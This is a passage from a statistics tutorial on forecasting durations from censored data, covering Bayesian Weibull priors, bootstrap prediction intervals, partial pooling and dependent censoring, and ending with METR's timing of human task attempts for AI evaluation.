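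Their worked example doesn't follow this recommendation. Chile had three earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in about 12 years, counting from the first. The example removes the first earthquake but adds no virtual event, so it uses an exponent of −2 and gives a 38% chance of no such earthquake in the next 7.5 years. The recommended exponent of −3 gives 23%. Anyone applying the rule to a short record should check which exponent it uses.

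Their main caveat is that the virtual event makes very low rates unlikely, so the rule predicts events too soon when the record is still short and there is good reason to think events are rare. They also advise against using the rule to forecast much further ahead than the record goes back.

### Priors for a Weibull distribution

Bayesian estimation of a Weibull distribution requires a prior for two parameters, shape and scale. The scale is hard to judge because it is the age by which 63% of cases have ended, and in heavily censored data far fewer than that have been observed to end. Its plausible values also depend on the shape. Suppose 2% of components fail within 1,000 hours. The scale is about 49,500 hours if the shape is 1, but about 3,700 hours if the shape is 3. Setting separate priors for scale and shape would therefore give weight to many combinations that contradict what is known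 about early failures.

Tian and colleagues recommend replacing the scale with a quantile, the age t_p by which a share p of cases have ended. The survival function is then

S(t) = exp[ln(1 − p) × (t/t_p)^k].

In the example, the 2% quantile is 1,000 hours whatever the shape, so separate priors for the quantile and the shape make sense. One of their suggestions is to set p to half the largest share of finished cases on the Kaplan–Meier curve. In the ten-case table that share is 71%, so the parameter would be the age by which about 36% of cases have ended, which is 6 or 7 months.

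They ask for each prior as a range that should contain the parameter with 99% probability. They suggest treating this range as a 95% one if it comes from an expert's judgement rather than earlier data, because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

For the ten cases, the prior on the shape matters a great deal. Given a shape k, the calculation is the constant-hazard one on a stretched time axis. With a prior that is flat in the logarithm of the quantile, the predictive survival function is

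(M/(M + t^k))^6, where M is the sum of t^k over all ten cases,

and the forecaster averages this over the posterior for k. If the prior is also flat in the logarithm of the shape, the 90th percentile is about 36 months, compared with 22.8 for the maximum-likelihood Weibull. Shapes below 1 account for much of the increase, because they imply very long tails and ten cases can't rule them out. If the forecaster has reason to believe that the hazard rises with age, and considers all shapes from 1 to 3 equally plausible, the 90th percentile is about 25 months. The median is about 10 months under both priors.

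### Two reliability examples with few failures

Tian and colleagues applied several priors to the data described earlier on bearing cages, which had six failures, and rocket motors, which had three. No more than 10% of the cages were supposed to fail within 8,000 hours, and the Navy wanted to know what share of the motors would fail within 20 years.

| | Bearing cages: share failing within 8,000 hours (95% interval) | Rocket motors: share failing within 20 years (95% interval) | Rocket motors: estimated shape |
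| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.6% to 99.99% | 2.3% to 99.99% | 8.1 |
| Bayesian, little or no prior information on the shape | 3% to 99.99% | 0.7% to 98% | 5.9 |
| Bayesian, informative prior on the shape | 15% to 92% | 0.8% to 16% | 3.4 |

For the cages, the informative prior put 99% of its probability on shape values between 1.5 and 3. The whole interval then lay above 10%, so the design did not meet its requirement. For the motors, the range was 1 to 5, because damage from repeated heating and cooling is a form of wear and shapes above 5 are unusual in practice. The upper limit fell from 98% to 16%, which would have helped the Navy decide whether to replace thousands of motors.

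Switching to Bayesian methods did little by itself. The intervals in the middle row are almost as wide as those from maximum likelihood, and nearly all the improvement came from engineers' knowledge of the shape. The conclusion about the cages is therefore only as reliable as the claim that shapes below 1.5 are implausible. For the motors, the informative fit also moved away from the estimate that assumes no particular distribution. With three failures at unknown ages, that estimate is weak evidence, but the conflict is still a reason to re-examine the prior.

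The prior for the motors in the middle row also carried some information. It put 99% of its probability on shapes between 0.2 and 25, because completely flat priors apparently gave no valid posterior for these data. When Tian and colleagues varied that range and the thickness of the prior's tails, the results hardly changed for ages between 11 and 14 years, where there was most information, but they changed enough to matter beyond 16 years.

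In simulated samples with at least three failures, default priors usually gave a well-behaved posterior. With only two failures, theory suggests a valid posterior exists, but with a flat prior the software often returned enormous or infinite parameter values.

What if the prior is wrong? Erto and Giorgio (2013), in *A note on using Bayes priors for Weibull distribution*, simulated tests of five components that stopped at the third failure. They compared estimates of the age by which 2% of components fail, setting the true value to 1. For a true shape of 1, these are the typical errors (root mean square), with the least weight on the prior that they tried:

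| Method | Typical error |
| --- | --- |
| Maximum likelihood, 3 failures among 5 components | 9.3 |
| Maximum likelihood, 16 failures among 40 components | 1.2 |
| Bayesian, 3 failures, prior guess correct | 0.5 |
| Bayesian, 3 failures, prior guess ten times too high and shape range off-centre | 1.2 |

Even the bad prior helped as much as dozens of extra components would have. But the test favored the Bayesian method more than it appears to. The "wrong" ranges for the shape had the true value at one end, so they never excluded it, and for a true shape of 1 the ranges were at most 0.6 wide. An engineer who is confident about the wrong failure mechanism could get much worse estimates.

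Erto and Giorgio also found that a bad guess was corrected less well as the prior's weight increased. They advise giving the prior less weight than the observed failures, since otherwise the analysis just reproduces the prior. For a gamma(a, b) prior, that means keeping a below the number of finished cases, which is impossible when none has finished.

### Two ways to compute the posterior

Outside the constant-hazard case, the posterior rarely has a formula, so software approximates it by drawing thousands of parameter values from it. *Truncated or Censored Data*, from the manual for the widely used modelling language Stan, describes two ways to handle cases that are still running.

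Bayesian estimation can handle running cases in two ways. One is to integrate out their unknown durations, which leaves S(age), the probability of lasting beyond the present age, for each running case and gives the censored likelihood again. The other is to treat each unknown duration as an extra parameter that must exceed the case's present age, and to sample it along with the other parameters.

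For the ten cases with a constant hazard and the 1/h prior, the second method could repeat two steps:

1. Given the current hazard, draw a final duration for each of B, E, H and J, above 18, 14, 8 and 4 months respectively.
2. Given ten complete durations, draw a new hazard from a gamma distribution with a = 10 and b equal to their total.

After many rounds, the hazards follow the gamma(6, 80) posterior, which has a mean of 0.075. As a rough check, at that hazard each running case lasts another 13.3 months on average, so the total is about 80 + 53 = 133 months, and 10/133 is again 0.075.

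Filling in the durations only once and treating them as data would be a mistake. The forecaster would seem to have ten finished cases instead of six, and the relative uncertainty about the hazard would fall from 41% to 32% without any new information.

Integrating out the unknown durations is usually faster than drawing them, because drawing adds a parameter for each of the 1,697 unbroken bearing cages. Drawing them is useful when the survival function S(t) is hard to calculate, or when the forecaster wants simulated end times for the running cases.

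### Partial pooling across related groups

Forecasters often have several small tables of cases, such as one from each office. *Partial pooling* gives each office its own hazard but assumes that all the hazards come from a common distribution, which the forecaster estimates from the same data. It is a compromise between fitting each office separately, which wastes information, and combining them all, which ignores real differences.

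Suppose that the records of many offices suggest a gamma(4, 40) distribution for their hazards. For an office with d ends in E months of exposure, the posterior mean hazard is (4 + d)/(40 + E). Its own data therefore have a weight of E/(40 + E):

| Office | Ends | Exposure (months) | Mean duration from its own data (months) | Weight of its own data | One over the pooled hazard (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
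| North | 0 | 10 | infinite | 20% | 12.5 |
| South | 6 | 80 | 13.3 | 67% | 12.0 |
| East | 40 | 200 | 5.0 | 83% | 5.5 |

North gets a usable estimate even though none of its cases has finished, and East keeps most of its difference from the others. The formula is the same as for any gamma prior, but here the prior comes from other offices' cases, so it is easier to defend than one based on personal judgement. If the offices had hardly differed, the common distribution would have been narrower and the estimates closer together.

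*Improving Reliability Estimates*, from the US defence research institute IDA, proposes Bayesian estimation for tests of military vehicles. The usual analysis divides miles driven by failures, separately for each vehicle type and test phase. This is the same as dividing exposure by finished cases. In the paper's example, the Bayesian analysis combines data across a family of four vehicles and three test phases.

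Pooling deliberately biases each group's estimate towards the average, but it usually makes the estimates more accurate than fitting each group alone (Ross, Markwick and Tiwari, 2026, *dirichletprocess*). It can make the estimate less accurate for an office that handles an entirely different kind of case. With only three or four groups, the data also provide little information about how much groups vary, so this variation needs its own prior.

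For Weibull models, pooling the shape more strongly than the quantile often makes sense. Offices may work at different speeds while their cases follow a similar pattern of ageing, and the shape is the hardest parameter to estimate from a small table.

### When the two approaches agree, and the objections to each

With a weak prior and plenty of finished cases, using a Bayesian approach makes little difference. Tian and colleagues simulated 5,000 Weibull data sets for each of many settings and checked how often the Bayesian 95% intervals for various percentiles contained the true value. With 35 or more expected failures, the share was close to 95% under both default priors they tested. With ten expected failures, it could be far from 95%. Their Weibull simulations used only a true shape of 1, although results for the lognormal were similar.

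The better of the two default priors gives very little weight to parameter values under which hardly anything would have failed by the cut-off. This improves the intervals, but it also makes the prior depend on when observation stopped, which is odd because a prior is meant to describe what was plausible before seeing the data.

The usual objection to Bayesian forecasts is that someone has to choose the prior. A manufacturer and a customer may not agree on one, and a regulator may not accept either party's choice. Default priors only partly avoid this disagreement, because there are several and their results differ most when few cases have finished. For the bearing cages, a flat prior gave more optimistic results than maximum likelihood at the high ages that mattered for the design decision.

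Maximum likelihood also has problems when few cases have finished. Its standard intervals rely on large-sample approximations, and different methods can give very different intervals, as they did for the mean of the ten cases. A plug-in forecast also leaves out uncertainty about the parameters, although there are ways to correct for this without a prior.

Maximum likelihood also involves judgement. Fitting an exponential distribution amounts to using a prior that puts all its weight on a Weibull shape of 1. A forecaster who is unsure that the shape is 1 can represent that uncertainty better with a prior that allows other shapes. A Bayesian forecast under two or three stated priors is the better choice when a 90th percentile rests on half a dozen finished cases. With hundreds of finished cases, the choice of distribution matters more than the choice between Bayesian estimation and maximum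 likelihood.

### Comparing models when some cases are running

Bayesian forecasters often compare models by the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability or density a model assigned to the observed outcome. To avoid scoring a model on the data used to fit it, they use leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each case with a model fitted to all the others. Suorsa and Vehtari (2026), in *Predictive Assessment and Comparison of Bayesian Survival Models for Cancer Recurrence*, warn that cases still running complicate this comparison.

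A finished case contributes a probability density to the likelihood, which depends on the unit of time, whereas a running case contributes a probability, which has no unit. Measuring the ten cases in days instead of months therefore lowers the exponential model's log-likelihood from −21.5 to −42.0, although the fit is the same. The six finished cases account for the whole change.

The scores of two models with different time units therefore can't be compared. Nor can those of a continuous model and one that predicts month by month, because for finished cases the continuous model gives densities and the monthly model gives probabilities. But if both models use densities in the same unit, changing the unit shifts both scores equally. The Weibull's log-likelihood for the ten cases is 0.4 higher than the exponential's whether time is measured in months or days.

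Suorsa and Vehtari give an example in which the ranking reverses. They simulated data resembling records of tumour recurrence after surgery, with observation ending after ten years. On the usual mixture of densities and probabilities, a Weibull model scored 56 points higher than an exponential one. When they scored only the predicted probability of recurrence within five years, the exponential model was ahead by 17.1 (standard error 4.4). A comparison with the Kaplan–Meier curve also favoured the exponential.

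The unit of time can't explain that reversal, because it cancels from the difference between the two models. Rounding is a more likely explanation. The simulation recorded recurrences in whole years, so every recurrence in the first year appeared at exactly 1 and none appeared earlier. That artificial gap suits a Weibull whose hazard starts at zero and rises. The five-year score is much less sensitive to the gap, but it discards most of the information about timing.

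Suorsa and Vehtari recommend dividing time into the intervals in which the data were recorded and replacing each finished case's density with the probability that it ended in its interval, as for interval-censored cases. This deals with both problems, since every case then contributes a probability and models in continuous and discrete time can be compared. Intervals shorter than the recording unit add computation but no information, while longer ones blur differences in timing.

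## Forecasting running and new cases, with intervals

A forecaster who has fitted a distribution can use it for three kinds of forecast:

- how long a new case will last
- how much longer a running case will last
- how many of the running cases will finish by a given date

The new-case forecast comes straight from S(t), which the fits to the ten-case table have already supplied. The other two forecasts need an extra step because a running case has already survived to its present age. *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* (Lewis-Beck, Tian and Meeker, 2020) uses the term *new-sample prediction* for forecasts about new units and *within-sample prediction* for forecasts about the units that supplied the data. A large sample makes simple intervals accurate for new cases, but not for the number of running cases that will finish.

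### The remaining time of one running case

Suppose a case has age a. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that it lasts at least u longer is

P(T > a + u | T > a) = S(a + u) / S(a),

because every case that outlasts a + u has also outlasted a. The chance that it finishes within u is one minus this ratio.

For case B, a is 18 months. With a constant hazard and a mean of 13.3 months, the chance that B lasts another six months is exp(−24/13.3)/exp(−18/13.3) = exp(−6/13.3) = 64%, so it has a 36% chance of finishing in that time. Other fits give other answers:

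| Fit | Chance that B finishes within 6 months | Median remaining time (months) | 90% bound on remaining time (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, finished cases only | 63% | 4.2 | 13.8 |
| Exponential | 36% | 9.2 | 30.7 |
| Exponential, Bayesian (1/h prior) | 35% | 9.8 | 37.4 |
| Weibull | 55% | 5.2 | 16.0 |
| Weibull, Bayesian (flat priors) | 50% | 6.0 | about 30 |
| Lognormal | 38% | 9.1 | 37.0 |

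(The flat priors are the ones used earlier for a new case.)

Leaving running cases out of the fit distorts the six-month forecast most. For a case that has already lasted 18 months, three times the 6-month mean from that fit, leaving them out raises the estimated chance of ending within the next six months from about one in three to nearly two in three.

### How the forecast changes as a case ages

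As a running case ages, its chance of finishing soon rises, falls or stays level as the hazard does. The next table shows the chance of finishing within six months for each of the four running cases. The last column uses the Kaplan–Meier curve, which stops at month 18.

| Case and age | Exponential | Weibull | Lognormal | Kaplan–Meier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J, 4 months | 36% | 41% | 45% | 46% |
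| H, 8 months | 36% | 47% | 44% | 50% |
| E, 14 months | 36% | 52% | 40% | no estimate |
| B, 18 months | 36% | 55% | 38% | no estimate |

The Weibull and lognormal fits give nearly the same forecasts for J and H, whose next six months lie within the range of the finished cases, but their forecasts for B differ by 17 percentage points. The choice of distribution matters most for long-running cases, which are often the ones people most want forecasts for.

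When the hazard rises over time, the expected remaining time gets shorter as a case continues, but the forecast end date still moves later because each month the case survives rules out some early ends. Under the Weibull fit, the median total duration is 9.5 months for a new case and 23.2 months for B.

For one manufacturer's newer power transformers, whose hazard rises steeply, Hong and colleagues estimated a Weibull shape of 5.0 and a scale of 18.9 years. With those values, S(a + u)/S(a) gives a 90% interval for the age at failure of 10.5 to 23.6 years for a five-year-old unit. For a 17-year-old unit, the interval is 17.3 to 24.4 years, so its lower end is only a few months away. The researchers noticed this pattern in their own intervals and read it as a sign of high risk. As they were finishing the work, they learned that a transformer with such an interval had recently failed, though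 this is only one case. They describe most of the individual intervals as too wide to decide when to replace a unit, and recommend using them to rank units, for example to choose which ones get continuous monitoring.

A constant hazard is a risky default for long-running cases. *Bayesian prediction regions and density estimation with type-2 censored data* (2024) uses a list of 30 failure times and treats the ten longest as unknown, as if observation had stopped at the 20th failure. Total exposure by then was 35.79 time units, which gives an estimated mean duration of 1.79. Under a constant hazard, the ten survivors would be expected to last another 1.79 on average, but they actually lasted another 1.05. A shortfall that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the hazard were constant, so it is only weak evidence that the hazard was rising.

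### Why the age is not counted twice

B's age seems to enter the forecast twice. The forecaster puts S(18) into the likelihood to estimate the parameters, and then conditions on B having lasted 18 months. But a Bayesian forecast weights each parameter value by the likelihood and multiplies by the conditional chance, which gives

[terms for the other nine cases] × S(18) × S(24)/S(18) = [terms for the other nine cases] × S(24).

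S(18) cancels, and what remains is the probability of the other nine observations and of B lasting beyond 24 months. B appears once.

The ten-case table confirms this. Without B, the table has six completed cases and 62 months of exposure. With the 1/h prior, the predictive probability that a case like B lasts beyond 24 months is (62/86)⁶, and the probability that it lasts beyond 18 months is (62/80)⁶. Their ratio is (80/86)⁶, or about 65%, the same result as fitting all ten cases and then conditioning on B's age.

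A forecaster who leaves B out to avoid double counting, then uses a plug-in estimate, makes an error. The mean estimated from the other nine cases is 62/6 = 10.3 months, which raises B's forecast chance of finishing within six months from 36% to 44%. The forecaster is treating 10.3 months as certain, although B's survival to 18 months is evidence that the mean is longer.

### What a plug-in forecast costs for a single case

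A plug-in bound is too low on average, even when the distribution is correct and the fit includes the running cases. For the exponential distribution, an exact formula gives the size of the error.

Suppose observation stops at the r-th finish. The exposure divided by the true mean m then follows a gamma(r, 1) distribution; call this ratio G. The estimated mean is m × G/r. For a 90% bound, the forecaster multiplies the estimate by c = ln(10) = 2.30. A new case exceeds the bound with probability exp(−c × G/r), and averaging this over G gives

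E[exp(−c × G/r)] = (1 + c/r)^(−r).

The bound therefore holds with probability 1 − (1 + c/r)^(−r). For a 99% bound, c is ln(100).

| Finished cases | "90%" bound holds | "99%" bound holds | Increase needed for a true 90% bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 82% | 93.9% | 50% |
| 6 | 86% | 96.7% | 22% |
| 20 | 89% | 98.4% | 6% |
| 100 | 90% | 98.9% | 1% |

The formula is exact when observation stops at the r-th finish and approximate when it stops on a cut-off date. It also applies to the remaining time of a running case, because under a constant hazard that time has the same distribution as the duration of a new case.

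With six finished cases, the error is smaller than the one from ignoring the running cases. Ignoring them lowered the coverage of a 90% bound to 67% when the record was two mean durations long, so handling the censoring correctly should come first.

The last column comes from solving (1 + k/r)^(−r) = 0.1 for the multiplier k. With six finishes, k is 2.81 and the corrected bound is 2.81 × 13.3 = 37.4 months. The Bayesian predictive distribution with the 1/h prior gave the same 37.4 months, so the Bayesian bound has exact 90% coverage under this stopping rule, whatever the true mean. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2021), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, prove that Bayesian bounds for a new case with a particular default prior also have exact coverage for the Weibull and lognormal, when the data are complete or observation stops at the r-th finish.

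The coverage error of a plug-in interval for a new case generally shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size. A forecaster with a hundred finished cases can usually ignore it.

### How many running cases will finish

Each running case finishes by a given date with probability 1 − S(a + u)/S(a), and the expected number of finishes is the sum of these probabilities. For the six months after the cut-off, the expected number is 1.4 of the four running cases under the exponential fit, 1.7 under the lognormal and 2.0 under the Weibull. The number of finishes follows a *Poisson-binomial* distribution, which also describes the number of heads from coins with unequal biases. When the probabilities are all equal, as they are under the exponential fit, this is the ordinary binomial.

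Parameter uncertainty again makes extreme outcomes more likely. The plug-in exponential gives a 17% chance that none of the four finishes within six months and a 1.7% chance that all do. Averaging over the gamma(6, 80) posterior raises these to 21% and 2.6%. The cases share one unknown hazard, so if it is lower than estimated, all four will tend to run late.

Tian, Meng and colleagues (2020) prove in *Predicting the Number of Future Events* that the coverage of a plug-in interval for the count does not converge to the stated level as the number of cases grows. For a new case, this problem does vanish in a large sample.

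Suppose a very large batch of cases all started a year ago, 100 have ended, and the hazard is constant. The forecast for next year is about 100 ends. Next year's number will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10, so the plug-in 95% interval is about 80 to 120. But last year's number was subject to chance too, and could easily have been 90 or 110 with the same hazard. The forecast therefore has its own standard deviation of about 10, and the standard deviation of the total error is √(100 + 100) ≈ 14. As a result, the plug-in 95% interval contains the outcome only about 83% of the time.

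If the batch is a hundred times larger, the forecast is 10,000, next year's number varies by about 100, and the forecast is also uncertain by about 100. The interval and the chance variation it has to cover are both smaller relative to the forecast, and the interval still contains the outcome only 83% of the time. In the new-case forecast, by contrast, a larger sample reduces the error in the estimate but not the variation of a single duration.

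The theorem gives the limit for any distribution that meets standard conditions. Let v be the variance due to parameter error divided by the variance due to chance. In large samples, a one-sided bound that should hold with probability 1 − α (above one half) holds with probability

Φ(z / √(1 + v)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is its 1 − α quantile. As v grows, this approaches 50%. With a constant hazard and few ends so far, v is roughly the length of the forecast period divided by the time already observed:

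| Forecast period, relative to time observed | Limiting coverage of a plug-in "95%" interval |
| --- | --- |
| One quarter as long | 92% |
| Equally long | 83% |
| Three times as long | 67% |
| Ten times as long | 45% |

When the forecaster also has to estimate a Weibull shape, v is usually larger.

### Bootstrap corrections, step by step

A *bootstrap* measures how far an estimate might be from the truth by simulating new data from the fitted distribution and fitting again. The version that Tian, Meng and colleagues recommend for general use is the *direct bootstrap*:

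1. Fit the distribution to the real table by maximum likelihood, including the running cases.
2. Draw a new duration for every case from that fit, and censor it at the case's available time. Case F started 12 months before the cut-off, so if its simulated duration exceeds 12 months, it counts as running at 12.
3. Fit the same distribution to the simulated table.
4. Use the new parameters to calculate each real running case's chance of finishing in the forecast period, and from these the distribution of the count.
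5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times, average the distributions, and read the bounds from the average.

Step 4 has to use the real running cases at their real ages. Ratti, Perlino and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials*, which extends the method to clinical trials. The simulated tables are used only to estimate how far off the parameters might be. If the forecast used the simulated running cases, it would be for a different group of patients each time.

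(Their extension also covers patients who drop out. A case that leaves the records before it ends adds nothing to the observed count, so each patient's chance has to allow for dropout during the forecast period.)

The *GPQ (generalized pivotal quantity) bootstrap* is a variant that changes step 4. If a simulated fit overestimates the shape by 25%, the real fit may have done the same, so the method corrects the real estimate downwards instead of using the simulated one. For a Weibull, it replaces the simulated shape k* with k²/k*, where k is the real estimate, and adjusts the scale to match. With a real estimate of 1.36 and a simulated one of 1.70, the method uses 1.09. The correction matters in small samples because maximum likelihood tends to overestimate the shape.

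*Calibration* keeps the fitted distribution but uses a different percentile of it as the bound. The forecaster simulates a table and a future outcome, refits the model to the simulated table, and records the percentile at which the outcome falls in the refitted forecast. After many repetitions, the forecaster finds the percentile that 90% of the outcomes fell at or below and uses it for the 90% bound. For a new case with a constant hazard and six finishes, this is the 94th percentile, so the 90% bound is the plug-in forecast's 94th percentile, 37.4 months.

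The best method depends on what is being forecast. For a new case, Tian, Nordman and Meeker show that calibration reduces the coverage error from order 1/n to order 1/n², whereas the direct bootstrap leaves it at order 1/n. For Weibull and lognormal durations, the GPQ bootstrap gives the same new-case intervals as calibration. For the number of running cases that will finish, all three methods have the right coverage in large samples, but calibration is less accurate in small samples because it simulates the number of cases still running, which the forecaster already knows.

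Simulating a new table requires knowing every case's available time and how it came to be on the list. Hong and colleagues couldn't do this for transformers installed before the company's records began. Instead they refitted the model to the same data many times, each time multiplying every transformer's log-likelihood term by a new random weight from a distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1. They then used calibration to get intervals for individual transformers and for the fleet.

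### How well the corrections work

Tian, Meng and colleagues tested the methods on simulated Weibull data in 120 settings, with 5,000 samples per setting and 5,000 bootstrap samples for each of those samples. All cases started together. The expected number of cases ending before the cut-off ranged from 5 to 45, which was 5%, 10% or 20% of all cases. Another 10% or 20% of all cases were expected to end during the forecast period. The true Weibull shape parameter ranged from 0.5 to 4.

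The plug-in bounds missed their stated coverage, by more when fewer cases had ended by the cut-off. The direct and GPQ bootstraps came close to the stated coverage, though their upper bounds were slightly too cautious. The two differed noticeably only when about five cases were expected to end. Under heavy censoring, calibration gave upper bounds that failed too often and lower bounds that failed too rarely. The results exclude samples in which fewer than two cases had ended, up to 3.7% of the total in the sparsest settings, so they don't apply to tables with so few ended cases.

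Ratti and colleagues simulated trials of 1,000 patients who joined over three years, some of whom dropped out. The 95% intervals from their bootstrap had at least 95% coverage in every setting with dropouts. Plug-in intervals always did worse, and for long forecast periods their coverage stayed well below 95% even when the follow-up before the forecast was long.

The corrections make a modest difference in some real data sets and a very large one in others. Tian, Meng and colleagues fitted a Weibull distribution to each data set below. Each cell gives a 95% lower bound and a 95% upper bound, which together form a 90% interval.

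| Data | Ends so far | Forecast period | Plug-in | Direct bootstrap | GPQ bootstrap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product A, 10,000 units | 80 in 48 months | 12 months | 23–42 | 20–47 | 20–47 |
| Heat-exchanger tubes, 20,000 | 8 in 3 years | 7 years | 138–180 | 28–4,343 | 23–1,890 |
| Aircraft bearing cages, 1,703 | 6 | 300 service hours | 2–9 | 1–12 | 1–20 |

For Product A, the corrected interval is 42% wider than the plug-in interval. Someone stocking spare parts to the upper bound would order 47 instead of 42, at little extra cost.

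The tubes are part of the steam generators in nuclear power plants, and inspectors had found one crack in the first year, one in the second and six in the third. The Weibull fit has a shape parameter of 2.5, which means the hazard rises steeply, and it predicts about 159 more cracks by the end of year ten. The plug-in interval of 138 to 180 implies that this prediction is accurate to within about 13%, although it is based on only eight cracks. The corrected upper bounds are so high that, according to the paper, they are useful mainly as a warning.

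Most of the uncertainty about the tubes comes from the shape parameter. If engineers knew it was 2.5, the 90% interval would be roughly 80 to 265 cracks. If they knew the hazard was constant, the forecast would be about 19 cracks. Physical knowledge of how the cracks grow, or a few more years of inspections, would help more than data on additional tubes of the same age.

The direct and GPQ upper bounds for the tubes differ by a factor of more than two. In additional simulations with about five expected ends among thousands of cases, the GPQ bootstrap had better coverage than the direct bootstrap. With so few ends, I'd prefer the GPQ bootstrap but show both.

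### When the distribution is wrong

All these corrections assume that the fitted distribution has the right form. They allow for error in its estimated parameters and for random variation in durations, but a corrected interval can still be badly wrong if the distribution is.

Ratti and colleagues applied their method to a trial of treatment for childhood leukaemia. By June 2017, 164 of 804 children had relapsed, died or had another of the events that the trial counted, and 640 had not. Using only the data available then, the researchers forecast the number of further events by June 2021. The actual number, 62, was below the 95% intervals from the Weibull, the lognormal and the log-logistic (a distribution similar to the lognormal), even with the bootstrap correction. The intervals from ten models that were more flexible all contained it. A likely reason is that many of the children still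 well after several years had been cured, so the hazard fell faster than the simple distributions allowed.

Comparing fits would have given only a partial warning. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra parameters more heavily than the AIC does in a sample this size, ranked the Weibull last of the 13 models. But it ranked the lognormal third, ahead of eight models whose intervals contained the right answer. In simulations where the Weibull was correct, the flexible models' intervals had almost the same coverage as the Weibull's. But those simulations had 1,000 patients each, and a table of ten cases is too small for such models.

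Large samples don't protect against this kind of error. Lewis-Beck and colleagues fitted two models to warranty records for 63,132 systems, using data up to 2016, and forecast the returns in each month of 2017. The models differed only in how they treated the seasons. For the largest group, 95% intervals should have contained the actual number in about 23 of 24 forecasts, but those from one model contained it in 15 and those from the other in 19.

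### Reporting a range

When the forecaster cannot tell from the data or from knowledge of the process which distribution is right, they can calculate a corrected interval under each plausible one and report the intervals side by side. A combined interval should run from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. If any of the distributions is right, the combined interval has at least about the stated coverage, but it is wider than necessary.

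The cautious choice of distribution depends on whether the forecaster is more worried about short or long durations. Tian, Meng and colleagues call the Weibull conservative because it predicts more failures than the lognormal when both are fitted to the same early data. That is cautious for a manufacturer worried about early failures, but optimistic for someone waiting for court cases or building projects to finish. The Weibull's plug-in 90% bound on B's remaining time is 16 months, compared with 37 for the lognormal.

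How cases end can sometimes narrow the list of candidate distributions. The lognormal suits durations produced by many small effects that multiply together, as in the growth of a crack. If a case ends only when the slowest of many similar parts is done, theory suggests the Fréchet distribution, which has an even longer tail than the lognormal. A project that has to wait for its last subcontractor may be closer to this situation than to that of a transformer that fails at its weakest point.

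A fair summary for case B is a 35% to 55% chance of finishing within six months. Allowing for parameter uncertainty, the 90% bound on its remaining time is about 30 months under a Weibull and 37 under an exponential. The lognormal also gives 37 months, but that is a plug-in figure that doesn't allow for that uncertainty, so the corrected bound would be longer. A forecaster who has to give one number for planning could use 37 months and say that it could be too short if the hazard falls as cases age.

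## When running cases differ from finished ones

Every forecast for case B so far has assumed independent censoring. In *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*, Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025) take this to mean that the age at which observation of a case stopped should carry no information about its final duration, except that the duration is longer.

A fixed cut-off date usually meets this requirement, because it stops observation of every case on the same day, whatever state the case is in. B is censored at 18 months and J at 4 only because B started in month 2 and J in month 16. If conditions are stable, cases that start in month 2 have the same distribution of durations as those that start in month 16, so a case's age at the cut-off is unrelated to how long it will last. Delhelle, El Ghouch and Van Keilegom (2026), in *Copula based dependent censoring in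 cure models with covariates*, call this administrative censoring and model it separately from censoring that may depend on the outcome.

Sometimes the assumption fails across all cases but holds within groups. In an example from Lillelund and colleagues, cancer patients with advanced tumours both relapse and drop out of the study sooner. This makes relapse and dropout related in the data as a whole, but they may be unrelated among patients with the same grade of tumour. In that case, including the grade as a case feature solves the problem, provided it was recorded.

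### Why the durations cannot test the assumption

For each case, the forecaster sees only the end or the moment when observation stopped, whichever came first. Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that, however closely the time to the end and the time to dropout are related, some pair of unrelated times would produce exactly the same data.

The proof constructs two independent times, one until a case ends and one until it drops out. At each age, the hazard of the first is the observed rate of ending among cases still under observation, and the hazard of the second is the observed rate of dropping out among those cases. Together, the two times reproduce every observable frequency.

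In an example by Tsiatis, the probability that a case lasts beyond t and would not drop out before c is

exp(−0.1t − 0.2c − 0.02tc).

Setting c to zero gives the true survival function, exp(−0.1t), so 37% of cases last longer than ten time units. But cases that would last long tend to drop out early, which raises the observed rate of ending at age t to 0.1 + 0.02t. Assuming independence therefore gives a survival function of exp(−0.1t − 0.01t²), or 14% at ten units. More data of the same kind would never reveal the error, so Tsiatis warned against treating a good fit as confirmation of independence.

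Case features can make the true distribution recoverable. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which they do so for two families of regression models. The answer then depends on the regression model being right.

With a cut-off date, the forecaster can also look for signs that conditions changed, because it is known how long each case was available for observation, even if it finished. If conditions were stable, early and late starters should have ended at similar rates over the ages that both groups reached. In the table, one of the five earliest cases ended within 4 months, and so did one of the five latest, but this is weak evidence of stability and covers only those first 4 months. A better test is to wait and record what happens to the running cases, or to trace a sample of the cases that dropped out.

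### When observation stops for a reason

When observation ends at a cut-off date, each running case's age at that point is set by its start date. If observation instead stops at irregular ages, and more often for cases that look difficult, the reason for stopping is probably related to how long the cases take.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time skilled people need for it, so METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and timed them, with bonuses for success and speed. Many attempts at the longer tasks failed. The paper reports 286 successes among 558 attempts in one passage and among about 460 in another, so the failure rate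 was between 38% and 49%.

Kwa and colleagues leave out failed attempts and take the geometric mean of the successful times. (For 21 of the 169 tasks, they had no successful times and used researchers' estimates.) A failed attempt that lasted X hours could instead count as a running case of age X. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR says that this would increase the measured task lengths, and that it didn't do this because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

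In an invented example, two people complete a task after 2 and 4 hours, and two others fail after 3 and 6 hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.8 hours. In an analysis from March 2026, METR estimates that the logarithms of individual times scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.78. A lognormal model with that spread gives an estimate of 4.9 hours when it uses the density f for the successes and the survival function S for the failures.

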